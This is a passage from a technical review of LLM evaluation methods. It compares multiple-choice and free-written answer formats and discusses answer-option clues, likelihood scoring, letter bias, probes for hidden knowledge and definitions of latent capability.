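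Stronger models can also find clues that weaker models miss. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) studied 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options in eight random orders, without the question, and discarded any item it got right at least five times. Haiku scored 20% on the remaining 8,128 items, which is below chance. Also without the questions, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on these items and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49%.

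Some models seem to find clues in the options when they are only favouring one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% on the same items, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was the correct answer to 29% of the items. Ovcharov therefore subtracted the score that each model's preference for certain letters would earn alone. This left GPT-5.6 with an advantage of 26.5 points, Gemini with 24 and Llama with half a point.

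These clues are largely legal content. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions". A distractor replaces "minor" with "various", which no lawyer would write. A model that knows the law can recognise the real rule without seeing the question. GPT-5.6 has this knowledge, since it answered 96% of a sample of these items correctly when it saw the questions. Reasoning did not account for GPT-5.6's options-only score, although Gemini gained about 6 points from more reasoning. On LEXam, another law test, options such as "i and iii" refer to statements in the question and have no content of their own, and scores fell to chance without the question.

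*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models scored higher on HiToM, a test of reasoning about what people believe, when the answer options were removed. With the options present, the models often looked for reasons to support one of them instead of working through the story.

### Whether models use clues when they can see the question

A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when given one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with 820 questions arranged in pairs that had the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different right answers. A model that used only the options would choose the same one both times and score 50%. A model that ranked high on the original questions because of clues in the options should therefore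 have ranked lower on the pairs. None of the 12 models dropped markedly. The two rankings correlated at about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order.

This is good evidence that clues did not determine which of these models ranked highest. It is weaker evidence of how much clues raised their scores, because the ranking would stay the same if every model benefited equally. The new questions also had only two options, while the originals had up to eight, and the models predate today's reasoning models.

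Ovcharov's results don't settle whether models use these clues when they can also see the question. With the question visible, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 90.5% of a sample of the discarded items correctly, compared with 74% of the items that passed the filter. It may have used the clues, but the discarded items may also concern better-known law, which would make them easier in any format. GPT-5.6 scored 96% on both groups, so it had little room to benefit from the clues.

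A better test would run current models on questions that share a full set of options, and report accuracy as well as rank. The clue would point to the right option in half of the questions and to a wrong one in the rest. If the two halves were equally hard when models wrote their own answers, but a model choosing among options scored 90% on the first half and 70% on the second, the difference would show that the clue affected its choices. Rewriting the options to remove the clue, but not changing the questions, would show how much of the format gap the clue caused. These tests would still not measure the effects of elimination and working backwards, which can raise scores even when the options reveal nothing by themselves.

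### Chatbots answering questions about the news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on information that was new to the models, using questions about BBC stories usually less than a day old. On one day they asked the questions both with five options and without any, which gave 850 matched pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without, depending on which of three models graded the written answers. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered a smaller set of questions, to 22 points for GPT-4o mini. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats.

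The researchers ran this comparison to see whether ruling out wrong options was inflating the scores, but the comparison alone is not enough to tell. They had designed the wrong options to be hard to rule out, using near-miss figures and statements attributed to the wrong person. Blind guessing would raise a written score of 71% to about 77%, leaving about 10 points of the gap unexplained.

Another experiment in the study makes informed guessing plausible. With web search switched off, chatbots still chose the right option 51% to 61% of the time, although the events had happened after their training ended. Blind guessing would give 20%. If the chatbots did equally well on the questions they could not answer in writing, their multiple-choice scores would be between 85% and 89%, which fits the actual 86.9%. This check is rough because the two experiments used different questions, and the ones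 a chatbot fails to answer in writing are probably harder than average. Some of the success without search must also come from background knowledge rather than elimination.

The options could also have helped the chatbots search. In one case, English sources put Indian sailors at 10% to 12% of the world's merchant crews, while the BBC Hindi story gave 7%. Without options, a chatbot that found the English figure would give it and be marked wrong. If the options included 7% but nothing near 10%, it would have a reason to search again. To separate the two explanations, a tester could have each chatbot search and write its answer first, then show it the options with search switched off. Any improvement would come from elimination, matching or guessing, and any further improvement after switching search back on would come from better searching.

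## Answers a model recognises but does not produce

A model may fail to write an answer that it can choose simply because it ranks some other answer higher. Clues in the options need not play any part. Suppose a tester asks which gas is the third most abundant in dry air, and the model gives the possible answers these probabilities (the numbers are invented, and each answer counts as one token):

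| Answer | Probability without options | Share among the four options |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 0.40 | not an option |
| Water vapour | 0.25 | not an option |
| Argon (right) | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Neon | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Helium | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Methane | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| All others | 0.02 | not an option |

With greedy decoding, the model answers "carbon dioxide" every time. With likelihood scoring, it picks argon, because the two answers it rates as more likely are not among the options. If carbon dioxide had been listed, the model would have picked it instead. Sampling at temperature 1 gives "argon" in one run out of five, so ten runs have an 89% chance of including it at least once. A tester can therefore look for answers just below the most likely one by checking their rank or drawing more samples.

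### Models with half their parameters removed

*The Benchmark Illusion* used both methods to test models before and after pruning, which deletes some of a model's parameters so that it takes less computation to run. The researchers removed about half of Qwen3-8B's parameters with WANDA, which deletes those with the least effect on the model's calculations. They tuned WANDA on English text only, so it damaged other languages more. The model answered the same 200 questions in each of nine languages, once in writing with greedy decoding and once by likelihood scoring of four options.

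The main comparison uses only questions that the original model got right both when writing the answer and when choosing it from options. After pruning, the model could still choose the right answer but no longer wrote it on 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Because the comparison excludes questions the original model got wrong, it can show losses but not gains. Overall accuracy on written English answers fell by only 1.1 points, so the pruned model probably also got some questions right that the original had missed.

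Because the two formats start from different scores, the researchers compared the falls in accuracy using the adjustment mentioned earlier, headroom normalisation:

$$\hat d = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{floor}}$$

Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so accuracy started 65 points above chance and lost 3.2 of them, a normalised fall of about 0.05. The normalised fall was 0.10 when the model saw the options but had to write out its answer, and 0.21 when it wrote an answer without seeing options.

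Many of the answers that the pruned model lost still ranked close to the top. On questions where it could only choose the right answer, that answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000, compared with 17 on questions that the original model had already failed. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, the researchers then drew ten samples for each of 560 questions that the pruned model had failed under greedy decoding. The right answer appeared for 30% of these questions, compared with about 20% for the original model's own failures. For the pruned model, the rate was 59% in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali, the language with the largest share of answers that the model could choose but not write. A small drop in rank therefore probably does not explain most of the Bengali cases.

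Adding one worked example to the prompt also cut the accuracy lost to pruning, from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example may have brought out answers the model still had, or it may have shown the model what kind of reply the grading program accepts. The program looked for the reference text in the reply. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The second answer is vaguer than the first but consistent with it, and the program counted it as a failure.

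The researchers also tested whether a list of options helps just by showing the expected form of the answer. Options helped only when they included the right answer, which raised written accuracy from 46.9% with no options to 75.8%. Accuracy fell to 42.2% with three wrong options and 32.1% with four unrelated ones. The 46.9% matches the original model's greedy score in the sampling test, so this control was probably run on the model before pruning.

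The control does not rule out clues in the options. The distractors were right answers to other questions, and the prompt included a passage containing the information needed to answer, so a model could often succeed by picking the one option that appeared in the passage. Using distractors spelled more like the right answer hardly changed the results, but those distractors also came from other questions. The passage also meant that the experiment tested reading more than recall of stored facts.

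Two other pruned models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, showed the same pattern on 39% and 50% of questions respectively. Smaller Qwen3 models lost the ability to choose answers as well as write them, and only the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions showed a clear difference between the two. Phi-3-mini is smaller than both of those versions, so size alone does not determine the result. The experiments covered only compressed models and short factual answers.

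Ordinary training can produce a similar gap. In *The Future of Facts*, researchers taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to verify a fact before they could write it, and further training on unrelated facts weakened their ability to write the invented facts more than their ability to verify them. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training a model on a specialist subject lowered its score on TriviaQA, a general trivia test with written answers, from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady. The tests covered different facts, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison using the same facts.

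### Hidden factual knowledge

Sampling can find only answers that the model has some reasonable chance of writing. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internal calculations can identify right answers that the model almost never writes. They used about 1,700 questions on who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. For each question, they sampled 1,000 short answers from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the right answer if it was missing.

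They define knowledge of a question as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. If *A* is the set of right candidates, *W* the set of wrong ones and *S* a scoring method, then

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbf{1}[S(a) > S(w)]$$

A *K* of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The researchers calculated *K* with external and internal scores. The external scores used only the model's output probabilities, either for the answer itself or for "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained on other questions to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is right.

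Gemma-2-9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

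Across the three models, the probe's average *K* was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never wrote it. This figure fell to 7.2% when the count included only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

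These unsampled answers limit what better selection can achieve. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the missing right answers to the lists, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. That last gain is not available in practice, because adding the right answer requires already knowing it.

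Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that much apparently hidden knowledge is visible in a model's output probabilities. They asked a small Qwen model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. An internal probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" was stronger for the valid conclusion 89% of the time, so most of the information had reached the output. The model favoured "yes" so strongly that these differences never changed its answer, and correcting the bias with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the output shrank to less than one point.

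A bias of this kind cannot explain the *Inside-Out* result, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged. A more relevant finding by Villuri and colleagues is that, when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Scoring the *Inside-Out* candidates on such features would show how much of the probe's advantage comes from the wording of the answers.

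### Supplying the start of the answer

A small hint might be enough to bring out an answer that a model holds but fails to produce. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing Without Naming* by giving six open models definitions and asking for the words. They counted a failure only if the right word was missing from all 21 attempts. Among English failures with a clear multiple-choice result, the models recognised the word about 11 times as often as they did not. The ratio for Chinese was about 5 to 1.

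Choosing the right word in multiple choice did not show that a model knew it, because when the researchers replaced that word with a wrong one that loosely fitted the definition, models chose the replacement 28% to 41% of the time. The researchers therefore also gave each model the word's first letter and asked it to write the word. In another 20 attempts without a hint, models produced 11% of the English words they had missed. They produced 62% in 20 attempts with the right letter, and 5% with a wrong letter. For example, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the word was "unilateralism", but wrote the right word in all 20 samples when given the letter *u*.

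A first letter also narrows the search. The models may have retrieved a word they already associated with the definition, or they may have searched for any word that fitted both the definition and the letter. Xia and colleagues could not separate these explanations. In English, the models produced the right word in 53% to 73% of cases when given its first letter, and a different real word in 14% to 21% of cases when given that word's first letter. But the right word usually fitted the definition better, so a search would also produce it more often.

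Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer to trivia questions. Among answers with at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. It corrected about two thirds of errors where that token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third where it had ranked below the top thousand. Xia and colleagues recovered only 2% of failures when they gave first letters for facts other than word definitions. A token often reveals more than a letter. Sok and colleagues also counted a question as failed after one greedy attempt, rather than after 21 attempts as Xia and colleagues did, so their failures probably included many near misses.

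To separate recognition from the information in the hint, Sok and colleagues compared the right start of an answer with a wrong one that led to the same kind of answer and had a similar probability. For a question about an Olympic host city, they could compare "P" for Paris with "L" for London. The four models they tested continued the right start more confidently on 60% to 67% of questions, against 50% by chance. This suggests the models had some information about the answer beyond the hint. That information was rarely enough to find the answer unaided, because models were usually even more confident in their own wrong start.

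### Whether a model knows an answer it never writes

It is hardest to say whether a model "knows" an answer when it ranks that answer above all other candidates but never writes it in 1,000 samples. The model may still have a small chance of writing it. If that chance is *p* per sample, the chance of missing the answer in all *n* samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A thousand misses are therefore compatible with a probability of up to about 0.3%, and 20 misses with one of up to about 14%. But an answer that appears once in several hundred attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise it.

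The right answer can also rank first by chance. If a probe ordered the candidates at random, the right answer would beat *m* wrong ones with probability 1/(*m* + 1). In *Inside-Out*, the right answer ranked first but was never sampled on 9% of questions, which is about a sixth of those on which every sample was wrong. Chance alone would produce that rate if each list had five wrong candidates, but only a small part of it if the lists had dozens. The ranking also includes only wrong answers that the model wrote, and an untested one might have scored higher.

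Verification has a different weakness, because a model can approve the right answer without being able to tell it from an outdated one. *The Future of Facts* taught models a new answer to replace an old one, and the models then wrote the new answer but often accepted both as true.

The evidence that a model knows an answer is stronger if it later writes the answer without a hint, and reasoning sometimes makes this happen. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers per question from three models, with reasoning switched on or off. With reasoning, more questions had at least one right answer among the samples, in some cases nearly twice as many, even though most of the questions needed no chain of logic.

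Reasoning seems to help in two ways. On one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on a single attempt was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced with repetitions of "Let me think", so the extra computation helped even though the words had no useful content. Recalling related facts helped more, although recalling false ones made a wrong final answer more likely. Models may not use reasoning to full effect by default, since *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that further training can teach them to recall stored facts better. The thousand samples in *Inside-Out* were short answers from older models, so they do not show what those models could have answered if they had reasoned first.

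Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found the same pattern in much stronger models. They tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that leads up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. In models built for reasoning, turning on reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall. The definitions account for some of the gap between stored and known facts, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests but as known only if it passed all four questions.

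Some of the failures depended on the direction of the question. A model might say where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club. Calderon and colleagues found that most models had more trouble with such reversed questions when they had to write the answer, but not when the questions were multiple choice. They suggest that a model may be able to express apparently hidden knowledge only in certain contexts. On that view, if an answer ranks first but never appears in 1,000 samples, it makes sense to try other prompts, and to let the model reason, before deciding what it can do. If those attempts also fail, it is more accurate to say that the model recognises the answer than that it knows it.

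## Answers a model produces but does not choose or endorse

The format gap can also be negative. A model may write a correct answer and then fail to choose it from a list, or reject it when asked whether it is correct. These failures are harder to explain than a positive gap because the list contains an answer the model can write. They first drew wide attention as evidence that models do not understand what they write, but many of them result from how testers record a choice.

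### The Generative AI Paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argued that models learn to produce expert-looking text and images without needing to understand them, whereas people usually have to understand a subject before they can produce expert work in it. If *g* is performance at generating answers on a task *t*, and *u* is performance on tests of understanding, their claim is

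$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon$$

where ε is a reasonably large margin. In words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand clearly better.

The claim compares models with people, so it can hold even when a model's format gap is positive. Suppose a person and a model both write acceptable answers 80% of the time, but the person chooses correctly 95% of the time and the model 85%. The person's lead in choosing supports the claim, even though the model scored higher when choosing than when writing.

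In the selective tests, one of two ways they tested understanding, West and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write answers for 13 sets of language tasks, such as summarising an article or continuing a conversation, and also choose answers from lists. Paid online workers judged the written answers and did the choosing task too. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing, and on 7 sets both models did. The human writing scores came from each set's reference answers, so different people did the writing and the choosing.

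The researchers ran similar tests with images, but used different systems to draw the pictures and to choose between them. Midjourney drew a matching picture for 63% of the descriptions in DrawBench, a set of difficult image descriptions. The best choosing system picked the right one of two pictures 85% of the time, or 69% after correcting for guessing, while people made no mistakes. This supports the claim about models and people, although the best choosing system scored higher than Midjourney did at drawing.

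In the questioning tests, models wrote passages and then answered multiple-choice questions about them. People answered these questions more accurately than the models did. West and colleagues assumed that people would do even better on their own writing, but did not measure this. They also give examples of answers that they count as GPT-4 misreading its own stories. In one story, three friends build a house after years of "sketching designs". When questioned, GPT-4 answered that one of them, Bob, had sketched the house once. This answer is defensible, because the story mentions only one sketch that Bob made alone.

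How well GPT-4 chose the correct summary depended heavily on the distractors. When the wrong summaries described unrelated articles, it chose correctly every time. When they contained subtle errors, its accuracy fell to 19%, while people were consistently accurate. Blind guessing among five options would score 20%, so GPT-4 probably favored the wrong summaries. The researchers made these distractors by changing up to two names or similar details in the source and asking GPT-4 to write from the altered version. People wrote the correct summaries. In a separate comparison, the online workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones for their length and style. If GPT-4 has the same preference, its own wrong summaries had an advantage unrelated to accuracy.

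The writing task was also more lenient, since any acceptable summary counted as a success, whereas choosing the right summary required noticing a changed detail. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) likewise suggest that the difficult distractors may explain why the models did worse at choosing.

West and colleagues found the opposite in an additional experiment, which asked GPT-4 to write text under exact rules, such as a ten-word sentence with given words in third, seventh and tenth place. GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its text obeyed the rule than at obeying it. This fits the earlier argument that writing gets easier as the number of right answers grows. An article has many acceptable summaries, but few sentences satisfy a rule about three word positions.

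### Letters and first tokens

In most multiple-choice tests, the model answers with a letter, and it may favour some letters regardless of the options' content. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied this preference in 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. For six of them, they report scores with every right answer in the same position. On MMLU, a multi-subject exam, Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the options in their original order, 68.2% when the right answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. With every right answer at A, it scored higher than GPT-3.5, which had led it by 14 points in the original order.

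A model that chooses A too often may be biased toward the letter itself or toward whichever option comes first. To separate these biases, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option or the last. They measured bias by how much accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with normal letters and 5.1 with shuffled ones. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. The letters therefore caused most of this model's bias, but some other models still strongly preferred certain positions. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step reduced its bias only slightly.

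A model's preference for certain letters can make it miss a question it would answer correctly in writing, but can also give it a right answer by luck when the favoured letter is correct. When the option letters were removed, GPT-3.5's bias nearly disappeared, but its accuracy hardly changed (67.2% with letters and 66.7% without). *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some newer models avoid option D, but this also had little effect on average scores because the right answers were spread about evenly over the letters. So the bias matters more for conclusions about single questions than for a model's overall score.

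A model may also fail to connect an answer it knows with its letter, as GPT-NeoX-20B seemed to do on the school science test. This cannot be the whole explanation for stronger models, because the same models can handle letters well on one test and badly on another. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared answering by letter with likelihood scoring in 22 open models. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with likelihood scoring. On HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a passage, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with likelihood scoring. Lee and colleagues suggest that likelihood scoring suits HellaSwag because models learn by predicting how text continues. Showing the models up to ten worked examples narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

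In the lettered version of likelihood scoring, the tester checks only which letter is most probable as the first token and never reads a reply. This works badly if the model usually starts with something other than a letter. Suppose it begins with "Sure" 95% of the time, and gives A a probability of 0.4% and C a probability of 0.3%. The tester records A, even if the model's full reply would give C as its answer.

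In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the answers indicated by six models' first tokens with those in their full replies. On MMLU, the two disagreed on 51% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, although the instructions asked for a single letter. The model scored 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by full reply. For the largest Llama 2 model, the disagreement was only 13%, and the scores were 53.9% and 55.6%. In an opinion survey, a sample answer of "C" in the instructions led the largest model to favour C as its first token about 85% of the time, while its full replies were spread more evenly. Scoring the full reply can also lower a result. The smallest Llama 2 model refused to answer any of MMLU's moral scenarios questions, so only the first-token method recorded choices for them.

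Some of the same researchers found a larger difference in Gemma-7B, which often begins its replies with the word "Answer" (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Look at the Text*). The model scored 30.2% on MMLU when judged by its first token and 50.8% when judged by its full reply. If it could write correct answers to 40% of the same questions without seeing options, its format gap would be about −10 points by the first method and +11 by the second. Reordering the options also changed full replies less than first-token answers, except in a Mistral model that nearly always began its replies with a letter.

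### Different wordings of the same answer

Likelihood scoring can fail even when the model almost always writes a right answer, because the method scores only the exact wording of the listed options. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option. That leaves little probability for "whirlpool bath", a rarer phrase, so a wrong option such as "puddle" may score higher.

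The question about Earth's most abundant gas can show the arithmetic. Suppose a model gives "nitrogen" a probability of 0.60 and "N₂" 0.15, but the test lists the right answer as "dinitrogen" (all the numbers here are invented):

| Option | Probability after the question | Probability without the question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinitrogen (right) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Oxygen | 0.12 | 0.01 | 12 |
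| Argon | 0.05 | 0.002 | 25 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.04 | 0.004 | 10 |

The model writes some form of the right answer 76% of the time, and greedy decoding always yields "nitrogen", yet likelihood scoring picks "oxygen". Holtzman and colleagues fix this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a short generic phrase such as "the answer is". This adjustment for common words, described earlier, picks "dinitrogen" because the question makes that word a hundred times more likely than the generic phrase does.

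The correction raised the score of the largest GPT-3 model on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 33.2% to 58.0%. Dividing by length instead raised it to 43.8%. On HellaSwag, however, the correction lowered the score from 57.6% to 53.5%. Holtzman and colleagues think this is because many of HellaSwag's wrong endings are strange sentences even out of context, so a model can reject them without considering the passage. GPT-3 scored 43.5% on HellaSwag without seeing the passage. The high likelihood scores that Lee and colleagues found on HellaSwag may therefore come partly from the same clues, and not only from knowledge that the models failed to show when answering by letter.

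To check whether competing wordings caused the low scores, Holtzman and colleagues reversed COPA, a test of causes and effects. Normally the model compares the probabilities of two different sentences after the same opening. In the reversed version, each option became the opening, and the model scored the same sentence after both, so different wordings could not compete. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition was the main cause of the low scores, but their results are mixed. Plain likelihood scores rose for four of the eight models, fell for three and stayed the same for one. The researchers suggest that the reversed sentences were less natural, which could have hidden some of the benefit of removing competition.

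*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a measure of the competition. If *L* is the list of options and *G*ₗ is the set of all wordings that mean the same as option *l*, then

$$\text{competition} = \sum_{l \in L}\big(P(G_l \mid x) - P(l \mid x)\big)$$

In the invented example, this is 0.76 − 0.01, or 0.75, if the other options have no synonyms. Competition cannot change the model's choice when the total probability outside the list is smaller than the difference between the top two options. Here the total outside the list is 0.78 and the difference is only 0.07, so competition can change the choice. If the prompt led the model to put 95% of its probability on the listed options, and the top two differed by 20 points, other wordings could not change the choice. As the work's title indicates, moving probability onto the options does not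 always make the choice more accurate.

### Attractive distractors

A model can choose a wrong option that it would never have written, such as the dramatic summary in the audio benchmark *LongAudioSpan*. Likelihood scoring adds a bias toward options written in the model's own style, because a model tends to give such text high probability.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions that ask a model to answer as a writer from a particular time and place between 1831 and 1930 would have. The right answers come from books and periodicals of the time, and language models wrote many of the distractors. Among the questions that were hardest to grade, likelihood scoring ranked a model-written distractor above the authentic answer 55% of the time, compared with 37% for passages from other real sources and 17% for simple negations of the right answer.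 On fill-in questions, Qwen 2.5 72B picked the authentic text only 11% of the time because it assigned modern phrasing a higher probability, so the low score reflects style more than historical knowledge.

### Extra demands on small models

Having to answer a question can make a task harder for a model. To say which of two sentences is grammatical, it must understand the instruction, compare the sentences and reply with the right number. Hu and Frank call such requirements task demands, a term from research on children, who may fail a test because they misunderstand the question or cannot hold back a response. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, they compared the probabilities the models assigned to sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", then asked the models which sentence was more grammatical.

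Comparing probabilities generally gave higher scores than asking the model, and the difference tended to be smaller in larger models. The statistical evidence for this trend was modest in the grammar task (p = 0.046), and the difference changed little in two model families because they stayed near chance when asked. The difference also tended to shrink with training. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of the correct last word of a passage levelled off early in training, while the probability of giving that word in reply to a question kept rising.

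A probability comparison uses the same probabilities that determine what the model writes, although it produces no written answer. A model that assigns "chair" a much higher probability than the alternatives will usually write "chair", even if it gives the wrong number when asked about the two sentences. In other experiments, Hu and Frank compared writing an answer with choosing one by likelihood on two kinds of reasoning problem. They treated writing as the more demanding task, and the difference between the two formats was again larger for small models. Extra demands can therefore push the gap in either direction, depending on which format is harder for the model.

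### Negative gaps in newer models

Underwood and colleagues tested whether current reasoning models still fail to recognise good answers. They showed each model its own answers that had scored below 0.5 out of 1 in their grading, each beside an authentic answer. All the reasoning models chose the authentic answer more often than chance, between 71% and 84% of the time. Corrected for guessing between two options, those rates are 42% and 68%.

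Underwood and colleagues contrast this result with the *Generative AI Paradox* and suggest that reasoning may have changed how well models write relative to how well they choose. They also acknowledge that imitating the past may be easier to criticise than to do. The models might also have recognised the authentic answer by its style. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 identified a machine-written sentence about 1870s fashion partly because it was vague and ended with an empty compliment.

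The experiment cannot show that negative gaps have disappeared, because it used only questions the model had answered poorly in writing. A negative gap comes from questions where the model writes a good answer but then chooses a wrong one. To find those, a tester would have to start with questions the model answered well and offer each right answer beside difficult distractors.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, found models that give the correct sentence in a pair a higher probability but fail to identify it when asked. They used 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages, each pair differing in one point of grammatical agreement, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". They scored the models by comparing the sentences' probabilities, and again by asking which sentence was correct. They call the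 difference between the two scores the inarticulate gap and calculate it for models trained further after the base stage.

The same gap appears in base models. For Gemma 3 base models in the seven languages with the most text online, the gap fell from 47.3 points at 1 billion parameters to 7.0 at 27 billion. Since no score can exceed 100%, the smallest model was right at most 53% of the time when asked, barely better than guessing. In the versions with further training, the gap fell from 22.8 to 3.8 points. In languages with little text online, the gap was small at every size, but only because the probability comparison was close to chance.

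Model size does not fully explain the gap. Among the largest further-trained models in each family, comparing probabilities gave a higher score across all languages than asking did for Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters, by 21.9 points, and for Qwen 3.5, by about 2 points. For Gemma 4, asking gave the higher score, by 6.2 points. This reversal occurred because further training lowered Gemma 4's score by probability from 85.6% to 76.1%, while its score when asked fell only from 84.4% to 82.3%.

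These results do not contradict those from *Chronologic*. Chen and Jumelet tested open models with reasoning switched off and did not have them write freely, while Underwood and colleagues tested reasoning models on their own written answers. It is not yet known whether reasoning would close the inarticulate gap.

A tester can often find the cause of a negative gap by changing one thing at a time. If the gap disappears when the tester reads the full reply or accepts every wording of an answer, the scoring method created it. First-token mismatches and competition between wordings are scoring problems of this kind, and neither affects a test that lets a model reason and reads its final choice. If larger models in the same family have a smaller gap, and their probabilities are no less accurate, the small models probably have trouble with the format. Failures to link an answer to its letter and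 to report grammatical knowledge mostly follow this pattern. Letter preference shares features of both types, since it comes from the model but averaging over different option orders removes most of its effect on the score.

Attractive distractors are the most likely source of negative gaps in strong models, where a model writes the right answer but chooses a wrong one. Their effect is clearer on individual questions than in averages, because models score higher when choosing in most recent comparisons on matched questions. In *LongAudioSpan*, 6% of cases were right in writing but wrong in multiple choice, and models also score lower in multiple choice on some safety tests. Single runs can exaggerate such figures. If a model had an independent 80% chance of success in each format, it would be right only in writing on 16% of questions (0.8 × 0.2) by chance alone. To show a lasting negative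 gap on a question, the model would have to keep writing the right answer and choosing a wrong one over repeated runs and different option orders.

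## Which format better reflects what a model can do

"What a model can do" can mean three things. Stored knowledge is what the model has learned, whether or not it can express it in an answer. Unaided performance is what a user gets by asking once. Performance under strong elicitation is what a determined person could get with better prompts, many attempts, worked examples or further training. No format is best for all three, and a score that measures one well can be a very inaccurate measure of another.

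### What counts as latent capability

A latent capability is one that a model would show under suitable elicitation, even if it does not appear in an ordinary test. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if the model's average score over many similar questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline and small changes in wording do not remove it. A capability is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activations while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. A broader definition also includes capabilities that training would bring out, because anyone with a downloadable model can train it. But training can also teach a model things it did not know, which is a problem for the broader definition.

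The number of attempts matters too. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the probability *P* that one attempt at a question succeeds. If *P* is above a threshold δ, the model can solve the question reliably, and if *P* is below a tiny threshold ε, success is practically impossible. Between the two, results vary from run to run. A model that succeeds one time in five therefore counts as capable if δ is 0.1 but not if δ is 0.5. A user who can check answers easily might accept the lower threshold, while one who must act on a single reply needs a much higher one.

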